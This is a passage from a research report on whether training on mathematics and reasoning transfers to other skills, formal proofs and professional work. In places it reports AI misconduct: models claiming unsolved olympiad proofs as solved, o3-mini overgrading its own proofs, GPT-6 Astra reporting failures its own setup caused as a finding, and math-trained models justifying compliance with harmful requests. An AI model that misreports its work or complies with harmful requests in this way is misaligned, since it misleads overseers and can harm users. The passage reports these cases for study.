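The last two rows are not directly comparable with the rest, because they involve larger models and partly different tests. The two results for continued pretraining show why it is risky to generalise from one model. DeepSeekMath's biggest gains were on science questions, where mathematical text may have supplied useful knowledge. Rho-Math got worse at graduate-level science, and one of its four improvements was only from 37.0% to 37.2%.

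LIMO fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 mathematics examples with long solutions that included checks of earlier steps. The model's score rose from 26.4% to 44.5% on ZebraLogic, a set of grid puzzles about who lives in which house, from 65.4% to 73.1% on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, and from 50.0% to 55.1% on GPQA Diamond. The gain on short programming exercises was only 1.2 points. The training probably improved the model's use of knowledge it already had, since 817 examples are unlikely to have taught it much new logic or science.

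Huan and colleagues also audited LIMO and found that it improved on other reasoning but did slightly worse on all four non-reasoning tests. Its IFEval score, for example, fell from 79.1% to 75.9%. The two studies' results for LIMO therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Zhou and colleagues called the transfer broad because they tested only reasoning and programming.

### Why some supervised training fails to transfer

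Later experiments suggest that Huan and colleagues stopped SFT too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen3-14B base model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long solutions. After one pass through the data, they also found weak transfer to other skills, and some scores fell. They then continued for eight passes, compared with one and a half for Huan and colleagues. Scores outside mathematics first fell, then recovered, and on most tests ended above the base model's.

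Repeating training examples seems to help. With the same number of training steps, eight passes over 2,500 examples produced a GPQA Diamond score of 59.9%, while one pass over 20,000 examples produced 46.8%.

The form of the solutions mattered even more. Ren and colleagues trained further copies on the same problems with the exploratory reasoning removed, and on the same problems with human-written solutions that were often short or incomplete. Another copy learned from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by simple arithmetic to reach a target. The final scores, in per cent, were:

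| Training material | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics with the reasoning removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics with human-written solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

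The same mathematics problems could therefore raise the programming score by 18 points or lower it by 17. Countdown contains hardly any mathematical knowledge, yet it helped more with contest mathematics, programming and science than the mathematics problems did without their reasoning. This is good evidence that the models learned a way of working through problems, and that the subject of the problems mattered less.

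Transfer also depended on the model's size. With identical training, the 14-billion-parameter model improved in many fields, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse. Most transfer experiments use models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. The leading commercial models may therefore transfer skills better than these results suggest, but four sizes of one model are too few to safely extend the trend that far.

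Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out another way earlier comparisons were unfair. In their RL setup the model makes eight attempts at every problem, while SFT usually provides only one solution. When they gave SFT as many attempts as RL had used, about 138,000, including 98,000 with wrong final answers, it transferred about as well as RL. It did slightly better than RL when 90% of the attempts came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a stronger one.

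RL on mathematics raised the model's average score on their twelve tests of general reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8, but three of the tests accounted for about four fifths of that gain. The base model had scored only 9.2% on one of the three, the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. As with ACPBench, the model may mostly have learned to answer in the right form rather than to reason better.

### What carries over

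Training on mathematics may improve other skills simply because it teaches models to reason for longer. LIMO's answers to LogiQA questions grew from 414 tokens to 2,303 after this training. Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation using s1.1, another model trained mainly on mathematics with long solutions. When they had GPT-4o shorten the solutions before training, the resulting model scored lower than s1.1 on five of six general tests.

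But length alone does not make answers better. Ren and colleagues found that answers were longest early in training, when performance was worst, and got shorter as it improved. RL on mathematics also raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, from 79.8% to 91.4%, while the model's average answer shrank from 494 tokens to 201.

A more convincing explanation is that models learn useful procedures, such as checking a result or going back after a mistake. The Countdown result supports this, and Ren and colleagues found more self-checking in correct answers as performance recovered. Checking can also be useless. In a puzzle that Huan and colleagues gave their models, ten treeks weigh as much as three squigs and one goolee, and two treeks and one goolee weigh as much as one squig. The task is to find how many treeks weigh as much as one squig. Substituting G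 = S − 2T into 10T = 3S + G gives 12T = 4S, so the answer is three. The RL model stopped there. The SFT model found the same answer, but then looked for a mistake and solved the problem several more times.

Some gains may also come from imitating the form of such reasoning. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which just ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning scores. Persistence can also carry over in unwanted ways. Ren and colleagues' models complied with harmful requests more often after training on mathematics with long reasoning. The trained models produced justifications for helping in 67% of responses, for instance by calling the request educational, compared with 6% for the base model.

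Huan and colleagues favour a third explanation, that RL preserves skills because it changes the model less. They compared each trained model's next-token probabilities with the base model's. On IFEval, the difference (measured as KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions) was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for the model trained on short solutions. This fits the way RL works, since it reinforces answers the model already produces. The explanation accounts better for the model keeping old skills than for it gaining new ones. Another of their measurements fits less well. On non-reasoning tasks, the models' internal representations moved almost equally far under RL (36.9) and under SFT on long solutions (38.2), although the RL model improved on those tasks and the SFT model's performance collapsed.

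The most precise experiment on what carries over stays within mathematics. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, asked whether a model learns more from problems on the same topic or from problems with the same method of solution. They used two topics, probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting), and two methods:

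- Invariants: find something that never changes. Suppose someone writes the numbers 1 to 10 on a board and keeps replacing two of them with their difference. Whether the total is odd or even never changes, and it starts at 55, so the last number must be odd.
- Double counting: count the same thing in two ways. If every guest at a party reports how many hands they shook, the total counts each handshake twice, so it must be even.

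To prepare a model for probability problems that use invariants, researchers trained one copy on combinatorics problems that use invariants (the same method) and another on probability problems that use double counting (the same topic). Each of the four combinations of topic and method served as the target in turn, so that an unusually good set of problems could not favour one side overall. Across five models, training on the same method beat training on the same topic by an average of 10.8 percentage points. A second experiment with different topics and methods found a 14.3-point advantage, and training on the same method did better in all 40 comparisons. With Qwen3-4B, training on the same topic lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, while training on the same method raised it by 9.9. Similar wording cannot explain the advantage, because the same-topic problems were worded more like the target.

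Hou and colleagues reached a compatible result. They identified 138 solution methods in their training data, most of them rare. Models trained on larger datasets, which covered more of the rare methods, used those methods more often and more successfully on general reasoning tests.

If the same holds outside mathematics, training should help most with practical tasks that use methods common in mathematics, such as working through every case or testing a claim with a counterexample. It should help little with judging what a client wants. This is an extrapolation, because Goudarzi and colleagues tested only mathematics problems and models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) tested transfer in the opposite direction, from artificial reasoning tasks to mathematics, and found a limit even for shared methods. The models learned to look for a problem's structure,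 but they still needed practice in mathematics itself to carry out long calculations reliably.

### Whether mathematics is a special kind of training

Training on mathematics can improve other skills for reasons that aren't specific to mathematics, since training on another subject might help just as much. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared RL on mathematics, web questions and ordinary chat, with no reference answers used for chat. From a base of 58.5%, HumanEval scores rose by 24.4 points after training on mathematics, 25.7 after web questions and 23.8 after chat. Chat training also raised MATH500 scores almost as much as mathematics training did, to 79.2%, compared with 79.8%.

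Reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, and badly formatted answers were rare throughout, so the gains did not come only from better formatting. But the result greatly weakens the case that mathematics causes the improvement in programming. RL seems to have brought out abilities that the base model already had, and almost any sensible practice material was enough to do this. Software work harder than HumanEval's exercises might still benefit more from training on one subject than another.

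Other studies find larger differences between subjects. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared training in four fields and found mathematics the most useful, improving performance in all three of the others. Training on SQL, a language for querying databases, slightly lowered performance in mathematics. The comparison uses guaranteed minimum levels of accuracy, which can rank the fields differently than actual scores would. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models learned to pick the best of several candidate answers. Training on mathematics improved their choice of programs, but training on programs helped little with mathematics. One likely reason is that the reward for programming is less reliable, since a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests.

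In *When Domains Interact* (2026), by contrast, training on science, logic or puzzles improved mathematics scores. Logic and puzzle scores responded mainly to training on logic and puzzles. If mathematics improves with almost any training, a higher mathematics score is a sign that a developer's training is working but a poor guide to which other skills have improved.

### Training on formal proofs

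Nearly all of these experiments use informal mathematics with a single final answer. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on Lean proofs and then measured its performance on everyday tasks. Such training might help, particularly with programming, because Lean proofs are a kind of program code. But a model could spend much of its training learning Lean's syntax and the contents of its library, which are useless for most other tasks.

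The closest test is *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026). Its models learned to produce counterexamples, which were checked by a program written for each theorem. This improved their results on ordinary mathematics benchmarks that were absent from the training data. The improvement came from the RL stage, not the imitation stage before it. So training with a formal checker can improve informal mathematics, although the two skills are closely related.

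Within mathematics, writing a formal proof seems to be a partly separate skill from finding the argument. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) tested models on 298 university-level problems in Lean. Specialised training raised the score of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, an older model built for formal proofs, from 1.25% to 11.25%, slightly above the 10.62% scored by GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that OpenAI has since replaced. Models often found a promising approach but failed to turn it into valid Lean. Hints in ordinary language helped general-purpose models but sometimes made the specialised ones worse. Specialised training may have weakened their ability to use informal explanations, or they may have had no practice with prompts containing hints.

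The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) also warns against assuming transfer in the other direction, because better scores on informal benchmarks do not by themselves show that a model can write formal proofs. If skill does not automatically transfer between two forms of mathematics, there is even less reason to assume that skill in Lean transfers to office work.

### Transfer to agentic tasks

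Agentic tasks are a harder test of transfer, because a model must act, observe the result and decide what to do next. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) tested models in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Models did best after training on both mathematics and games in which they received a reward for each good step, but this result does not show that mathematics alone makes a model a better agent. Mathematics did account for most of the improvement in general reasoning.

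*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) provides more direct evidence that reasoning practice is not enough for agentic tasks. It describes a model that was first trained on difficult reasoning tasks without tools. After both received the same introductory training for agents, this model did much worse than a Qwen base model on most agentic benchmarks. Adding examples of tool use to the earlier training closed much of the gap. This improvement is stronger evidence than the original gap, because the two models also differed in other ways.

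Agentic training doesn't reliably improve academic reasoning either. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), a model trained to imitate successful actions in ALFWorld lost 6.9 points on GPQA Diamond and stayed about level on MATH500. Ordinary RL after imitation roughly preserved both scores. A method that combines RL with practice in critical reasoning did best, scoring 53.4% on GPQA Diamond and 87.7% on MATH500.

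In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a programming model, on 1,700 tasks built by experts and then tested it on six other benchmarks, including software projects that take several hours. They concluded that the model had gained little new knowledge of programming and had instead carried over "a way of finishing work". This suggests a limit to training on mathematics, because a problem with one numerical answer gives a model practice in reasoning but much less practice in delivering a complete piece of work.

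## Whether weak formal reasoning can coexist with strong general competence

A model can be useful at work and still fail at formal tasks that look much easier. Researchers documented such failures in 2023, 2024 and 2025, each time in models that had recently impressed people with something harder. Critics concluded that the impressive skill was shallow. Later models have overcome many of these failures, but not all.

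### Professional exams and long multiplication, 2023

OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated US bar exam but could not reliably multiply two three-digit numbers. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reported 59% accuracy on that task for GPT-4 and 55% for the cheaper model behind ChatGPT. That year, Marcus cited scores of 5.4% and 6.6% for two OpenAI models multiplying five-digit numbers.

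Dziri and colleagues tested language models on three tasks that a person can do by repeating simple steps. The first was multiplication, and the second was the "who lives in which house" puzzle. In the third, the model receives a list of whole numbers and must pick those with the highest total without picking two neighbours. For example, the right choice from 3, 2, 1, 5, 2 is 3 and 5. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest.

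Lack of training was not the cause. The researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, and it became almost perfect at the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it on every intermediate step did not help, and neither did extending training to 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000.

One of two proposed explanations is that models learn shortcuts. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a model can get it right without doing the multiplication. When a trained model correctly answered problems of a size it had not been trained on, its working contained at least one mistake 82.3% of the time.

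The other explanation is that errors accumulate. If each step independently goes wrong with probability ε and the model never recovers from an error, it completes n steps correctly with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate per step, the chance of completing 100 steps correctly is about 37%.

Models have since improved a great deal at mental arithmetic. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, asked GPT-5.2 to multiply pairs of numbers without written working or a calculator. It got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right. Its first mistake was 127 × 82, for which it answered 10,314 instead of 10,414.

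### Irrelevant details in school problems, 2024

By 2024 the best models scored about 95% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) suspected that familiarity with the questions explained part of this score. For *GSM-Symbolic*, they turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers.

They also made harder versions by adding conditions. In one, a hotel phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes, $0.50 for the next 15 and $0.30 after that, with 25% off any bill above $10. A 60-minute call costs 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24 before the discount and $18 after it.

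A last set contained a statement that had no bearing on the answer. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. These were some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant statement |
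|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The weakest result is the effect of changing names and numbers, which was tiny for GPT-4o. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops in accuracy are not statistically significant under a test that other researchers prefer. Adding irrelevant statements had a much larger effect, which chance cannot explain.

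Some of these questions are arguably unfair, because people usually mention a fact only if it matters. A careful person might hesitate when asked how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Other mistakes can't be excused this way. When given today's prices and asked for today's bill, o1-preview took off 10% because prices had been lower last year.

Changing the numbers also lowered the scores of later, stronger models. In *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, Hong, Wu and colleagues wrote five new versions of each of 115 competition problems. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 97.4% on the originals and 92.5% on the new versions, and GPT-4o scored 83.5% and 76.7%.

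These errors were concentrated on particular problems. If o3-mini had an independent 92.5% chance of solving each new version, it would get all five right for about 68% of the problems, but it did so for 82.6%. On seven problems it solved the original but at most one of the five new versions, as one would expect if it had memorised the original answer. But GPT-4o, a much weaker model, also had seven such problems, so some of the generated questions or answers may have been faulty.

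### Right answers and wrong proofs, 2025

In early 2025 the best reasoning models matched top human contestants on the AIME, where only the final answer counts. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested eleven models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. Each model attempted every problem four times. Two expert judges marked each proof out of 7, so the maximum total for the six problems was 42.

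An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 did best with 12.6 points, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.3, o3 with 9.1 and o4-mini with 8.0. The other seven models scored 2.0 or less. The models' arithmetic was now mostly sound, and their most common errors were logical, such as leaving steps unjustified or calling a crucial step trivial.

Training on final answers probably contributed. Developers commonly tell models to put the answer in a marked box, where a program can find it and assign a reward. One olympiad problem asked for all whole numbers k with a certain property. The model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number has it, but put only 2 in the box.

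Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed that they had. The only notable exceptions were two attempts by o3.

This weakness in proofs did not last long. In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that a version of Gemini had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (cited in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, 2025). MathArena's false-statement test shows that bluffing has lasted longer, at least in models with downloadable weights.

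### The Tower of Hanoi dispute, 2025

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems that they could make harder without changing the rules. The team, also at Apple, tested reasoning models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles:

- Tower of Hanoi: the puzzle of moving a stack of discs between pegs.
- Checker Jumping: swap the red and blue pieces in a row that has one empty space.
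- River Crossing: ferry actors and their agents across a river without leaving any actor with another's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

In these puzzle tests, a program checked every move, and a single illegal move counted as failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves. Models began to fail at seven or eight discs, and with more discs their accuracy fell to about zero. They also failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Near the point of failure, the models reasoned for less time, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no difference.

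Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiment, first for requiring such long answers. At about 10 tokens per move, 13 discs need about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the limit of 64,000, but eight discs need only about 2,600. Lawsen also suggested that models choose to stop early, and quoted one that had written "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early does not explain the errors Shojaee and colleagues observed with eight discs, where the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

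*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed at around eight discs.

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was stronger. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, yet the original study counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases and replied that the models had already failed with three pairs. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four.

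This puzzle is easy despite its length. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, so everybody always stays with their own agent. Gemini repeated this rule without a mistake for 197 moves, made up of 99 crossings and 98 returns. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where it failed a much shorter puzzle that required searching for one of the few sequences of moves that work.

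Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. The program is a textbook exercise, so the models may have remembered it. They evidently had the method in some form but could not carry it out step by step without code for long.

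Scoring may also explain part of the apparent collapse. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with eight discs. If mistakes are independent, this corresponds to 99.3% accuracy on each of the 255 moves. The same accuracy over the 511 moves for nine discs would give a success rate of 3%, so a steady error rate below 1% can look like a sudden breakdown. Mistakes were not fully independent, however, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve discs even though it got past move 100 with ten.

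### The critics' argument

The critics' case, put together from these studies and from Marcus, has two premises and a conclusion:

- Practical work needs reliable rule-following.
- Failures on formal tasks show that models lack it.
- Their practical competence is therefore shallow.

The premise about practical work is true of tasks such as payroll, where one misapplied rule makes somebody's pay wrong. But only the process as a whole has to be reliable. Accountants cannot multiply five-digit numbers in their heads either, so they use spreadsheets, and colleagues check the results.

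Shojaee and colleagues anticipate this reply by asking how a model that cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps could write complex code or coordinate several tools. The question is reasonable, but the evidence is against them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the models that failed at the Tower of Hanoi when writing out the moves but solved it by writing a program. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the best models at repairing software, although it could solve hardly any research-level mathematics problems.

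The premise about formal failures groups together models that never learned the rule, models that know the rule but misapply it, and models that misread the question. In 2023, the evidence suggested that GPT-3 had not learned the rule, since it failed as soon as problems were larger than those it had trained on.

Sato found signs that larger models rely less on memorisation when multiplying, based on seven sizes of Qwen2.5. In the smallest, accuracy on a product had a correlation of 0.27 with how often related numbers appeared in a large collection of web text, which suggests some memorisation. In the largest, the correlation was 0.04. The mistakes also changed with size. A small model gave 1 × 21 as 42, while a larger one gave 34 × 29 as 1,006 instead of 986, the kind of slip people make when carrying a digit. This evidence is indirect, but it weakens Marcus's claim that language models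 never acquire a procedure for multiplication.

The conclusion that this competence is "shallow" is false if the word means that the competence is not real, because a working program is useful even if the model that wrote it does badly at puzzles. The studies support the conclusion much better if "shallow" means unreliable on tasks that look unlike earlier ones.

### How competence survives formal weakness

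Many professional tasks require a lot of knowledge but only a few steps of reasoning. A model with a 1% error rate per step completes two steps correctly 98% of the time. It can therefore pass an exam that mostly requires recalling a rule and applying it once, yet fail at long multiplication, which takes many steps. Dziri and colleagues recommended using models for tasks where the chain of steps is short or an approximate answer is enough.

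Calculators and program code handle longer chains, because the model only has to set up the calculation. A calculator makes 127 × 82 trivial, but it doesn't help with the kiwi problem, because a model that subtracts the five small kiwis will still get 185. Tools correct mistakes in carrying out a plan, but they don't correct a plan based on a misreading. The model also has to call the tool, and Sato points out that it may not when the numbers are small.

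Tests allow a model to recover from mistakes. Suppose that at each step correct work goes wrong with probability ε, and that faulty work becomes correct again with probability c. In the long run the two effects balance. If s is the probability that the work is correct at a given moment, then

s × ε = (1 − s) × c, so s = c / (c + ε).

Dziri and colleagues derived the same limit to show why long tasks fail. They assumed that c is tiny, because a model that has gone wrong recovers only by luck. If ε is 1% and c is 0.01%, the work is correct only 1% of the time. A good set of software tests makes c much larger, because a failed test shows the model that something is wrong and often where. If c is 50% and ε is still 1%, the work is correct 98% of the time.

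This works only if the check is more reliable than the model's own assessment of its work. When Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini grade the olympiad proofs using a marking scheme and a correct solution, it gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while human judges had given them 0.9. Proofs in ordinary language therefore had no equivalent of a software test in early 2025, whereas Lean provides one for formal proofs.

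### Where the critics were right

The critics were right that good average scores can hide failures on inputs that differ only slightly from familiar ones. For office work, the most important example is probably Mirzadeh and colleagues' use of irrelevant statements in their questions. Office work doesn't involve moving discs between pegs, but emails and contracts often include details that have no bearing on the question.

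Averages are also a poor guide when every answer matters. Sato measures a model's "zero-error horizon", the largest problem size up to which it makes no mistakes. Two Qwen2.5 models both scored 98.6% on products up to 99 × 99, but one made its first mistake when a factor reached 34 and the other at 43. The measure is deliberately strict, since a single error determines the horizon. Rewording the request can also change the horizon.

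On other tasks GPT-5.2's horizon was surprisingly short. It said that 11000 contains an odd number of ones, and it judged a string of eleven brackets to be balanced, although a balanced string must have an even number of brackets. These prompts allowed no written reasoning, but the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering also often got bracket questions wrong in the ordinary web interface. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2, and newer models may not make these particular mistakes.

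Haznitrama and colleagues found different weaknesses when they gave ten models tests that psychologists use on people. In one, a token is hidden in one of several boxes. Once the player finds it, it moves to a box that has not held it before, so the player must track which boxes are still possible. The models could see a record of all earlier moves. The best ones matched people when the game was in text, but most did worse when it was in pictures. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with pictures alone and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description with no new information.

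In a card-sorting test, the player must work out an unstated rule from feedback. The weaker models made most of their errors after they had found the right rule, when they drifted away from it or went back to one that the feedback had ruled out. Results also varied between identical runs. On the easy picture version of the box game, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.38, so a single run could have greatly overstated or understated its ability.

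## Whether strong mathematics carries over to professional work

Some AI systems prove difficult theorems and do almost nothing else. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five human contestants solved. DeepMind trained it by reinforcement learning on millions of problems in Lean, and people had to translate the olympiad problems into Lean for it. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2, both from 2025, are language models further trained to write Lean. At their best settings, they solved 88.9% and 90.4% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of school and contest problems.

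These provers show that a system can be excellent at formal proof and useless for office work, which is unsurprising because nobody trained them for it. They mainly show that a Lean score is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of system produced it. General-purpose models are a fairer test, since their developers sell them for professional work as well as for mathematics.

### Proofs about working code

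Formal proof is practical work in a few industries. Amazon Web Services maintains s2n-bignum, a library of assembly-language routines for arithmetic on the very large numbers used in cryptography. Experts have proved the routines correct in HOL Light, a proof checker. The benchmark s2n-bignum-bench gives a model the formal statement of what a routine should do and requires a proof that HOL Light accepts within a time limit.

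Consider a routine that adds two 256-bit numbers, a and b. The processor handles 64 bits at a time, so it stores each number as four words and adds them in pairs, carrying as one does on paper. At step i it computes

sᵢ + 2⁶⁴cᵢ₊₁ = aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ,

where sᵢ is a word of the result, cᵢ is the carry coming in (with c₀ = 0) and cᵢ₊₁ is the carry going out. Multiplying each equation by 2⁶⁴ⁱ and adding all four makes the intermediate carries cancel, which leaves

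s + 2²⁵⁶c₄ = a + b.

The mathematics is school arithmetic. Most of the work is proving that each instruction performs its step, that the carry survives until the next instruction uses it, and that the routine never overwrites memory it should leave alone. A contest problem usually depends on one or two ideas, while a proof about machine code can require getting hundreds of dull facts exactly right.

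The s2n-bignum-bench paper argues that success at competition mathematics does not by itself show that a model can prove things about real code. The benchmark also requires a model trained on Lean to work in a less familiar language. But it leaves out much of a verification engineer's job, because human experts have already specified precisely what each routine must do.

### Epoch AI's own work as a test

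Epoch AI has tested general-purpose models on work that had no formal specification. The project began in February 2026, when Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI agents to do Ho's own job. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the method, which was to pick tasks that people do regularly, judge how well AI does them, and repeat the exercise as models improve. The agents failed every task, though Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

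Epoch AI later expanded the idea into its Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October edition, in which six models attempted 11 tasks from five areas:

- graphic design
- short research reports
- interactive data tools
- research on AI data centres
- the design of research projects

Each model received roughly the context a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch AI graded the results by hand, using the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

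Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with an average score of 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn against taking this score to mean that the models are 65% of the way to automation, because models may meet the easier requirements first and one serious fault can make everything else worthless. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back each of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

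In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models, and it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The program ran and the percentages were presumably right, but the conclusion was wrong because Astra had not checked whether its own setup could have caused the result. A researcher who noticed so many empty answers would normally check the settings first.

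The graphic design tasks failed in a different way. Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a chart with more information than a reader could take in, while Epoch AI's designer made a simple one. All the leading commercial models did better at well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks such as designing an informative experiment. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

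The October result counts against ranking models by mathematical ability. GPT-6 Astra held the record on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's index and, by late October, led Claude Fable 5.1 by 169 to 166 on the general version, but the two models did equally well on Epoch AI's own work.

The difference was much larger in November, when Hong tested six models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, even though the two roughly tie on the general index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, a record at the time.

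With so few tasks, chance could account for part of the 17 points. If the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. A gap of 17 would then be a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The index combines many subjects, so the comparison doesn't isolate mathematics. It does suggest that two models with the same overall benchmark score can differ greatly in how much of their work an employer would accept.

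No model met the employee standard on any task in November, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This matters because the easiest way to fix poor work would be to have the model review and improve it, and a model that cannot recognise the better version has little to guide its revisions.

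The scores may understate how much of Epoch AI's work models can do. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the organization now partly automates that step. If it keeps dropping tasks that models have mastered, the average score will always reflect performance on the tasks that remain difficult.

### Freelance projects

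The Remote Labor Index tests models on freelance projects. Human evaluators compare each model's work with that of the professional who did the job. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could both solve most of the research problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, yet they failed to satisfy the evaluators on the great majority of ordinary projects.

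This contrast is partly misleading because many of the projects require good vision and skill with professional design software, which mathematics hardly uses. A brilliant mathematician without those skills would also fail to redesign an engagement ring in 3D. The low score is stronger evidence that jobs need skills mathematics doesn't supply than that models reason poorly.

The Remote Labor Index projects also cast doubt on whether length is the main reason models fail at professional work. Success did not fall as the professional's working time rose. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game, and finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would have taken a person hours. In coding, however, longer tasks are harder for models. The British government's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* emphasised long tasks that require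 a worker to stay on track and correct mistakes, and reported that people still had the advantage on tasks of more than a few hours.

### Office documents and frontier professions

Models do far better on OpenAI's GDPval. In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

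GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare a model's work with a professional's, so their standards are more similar than the scores suggest. Their tasks differ more. GDPval's tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and presentations from instructions and reference files supplied at the start. This suits language models and removes the need to find out what the client wants. A score of 83% therefore means that a model can often produce a good document once somebody has defined the job well, not that it could do 83% of the work in the occupations GDPval covers.

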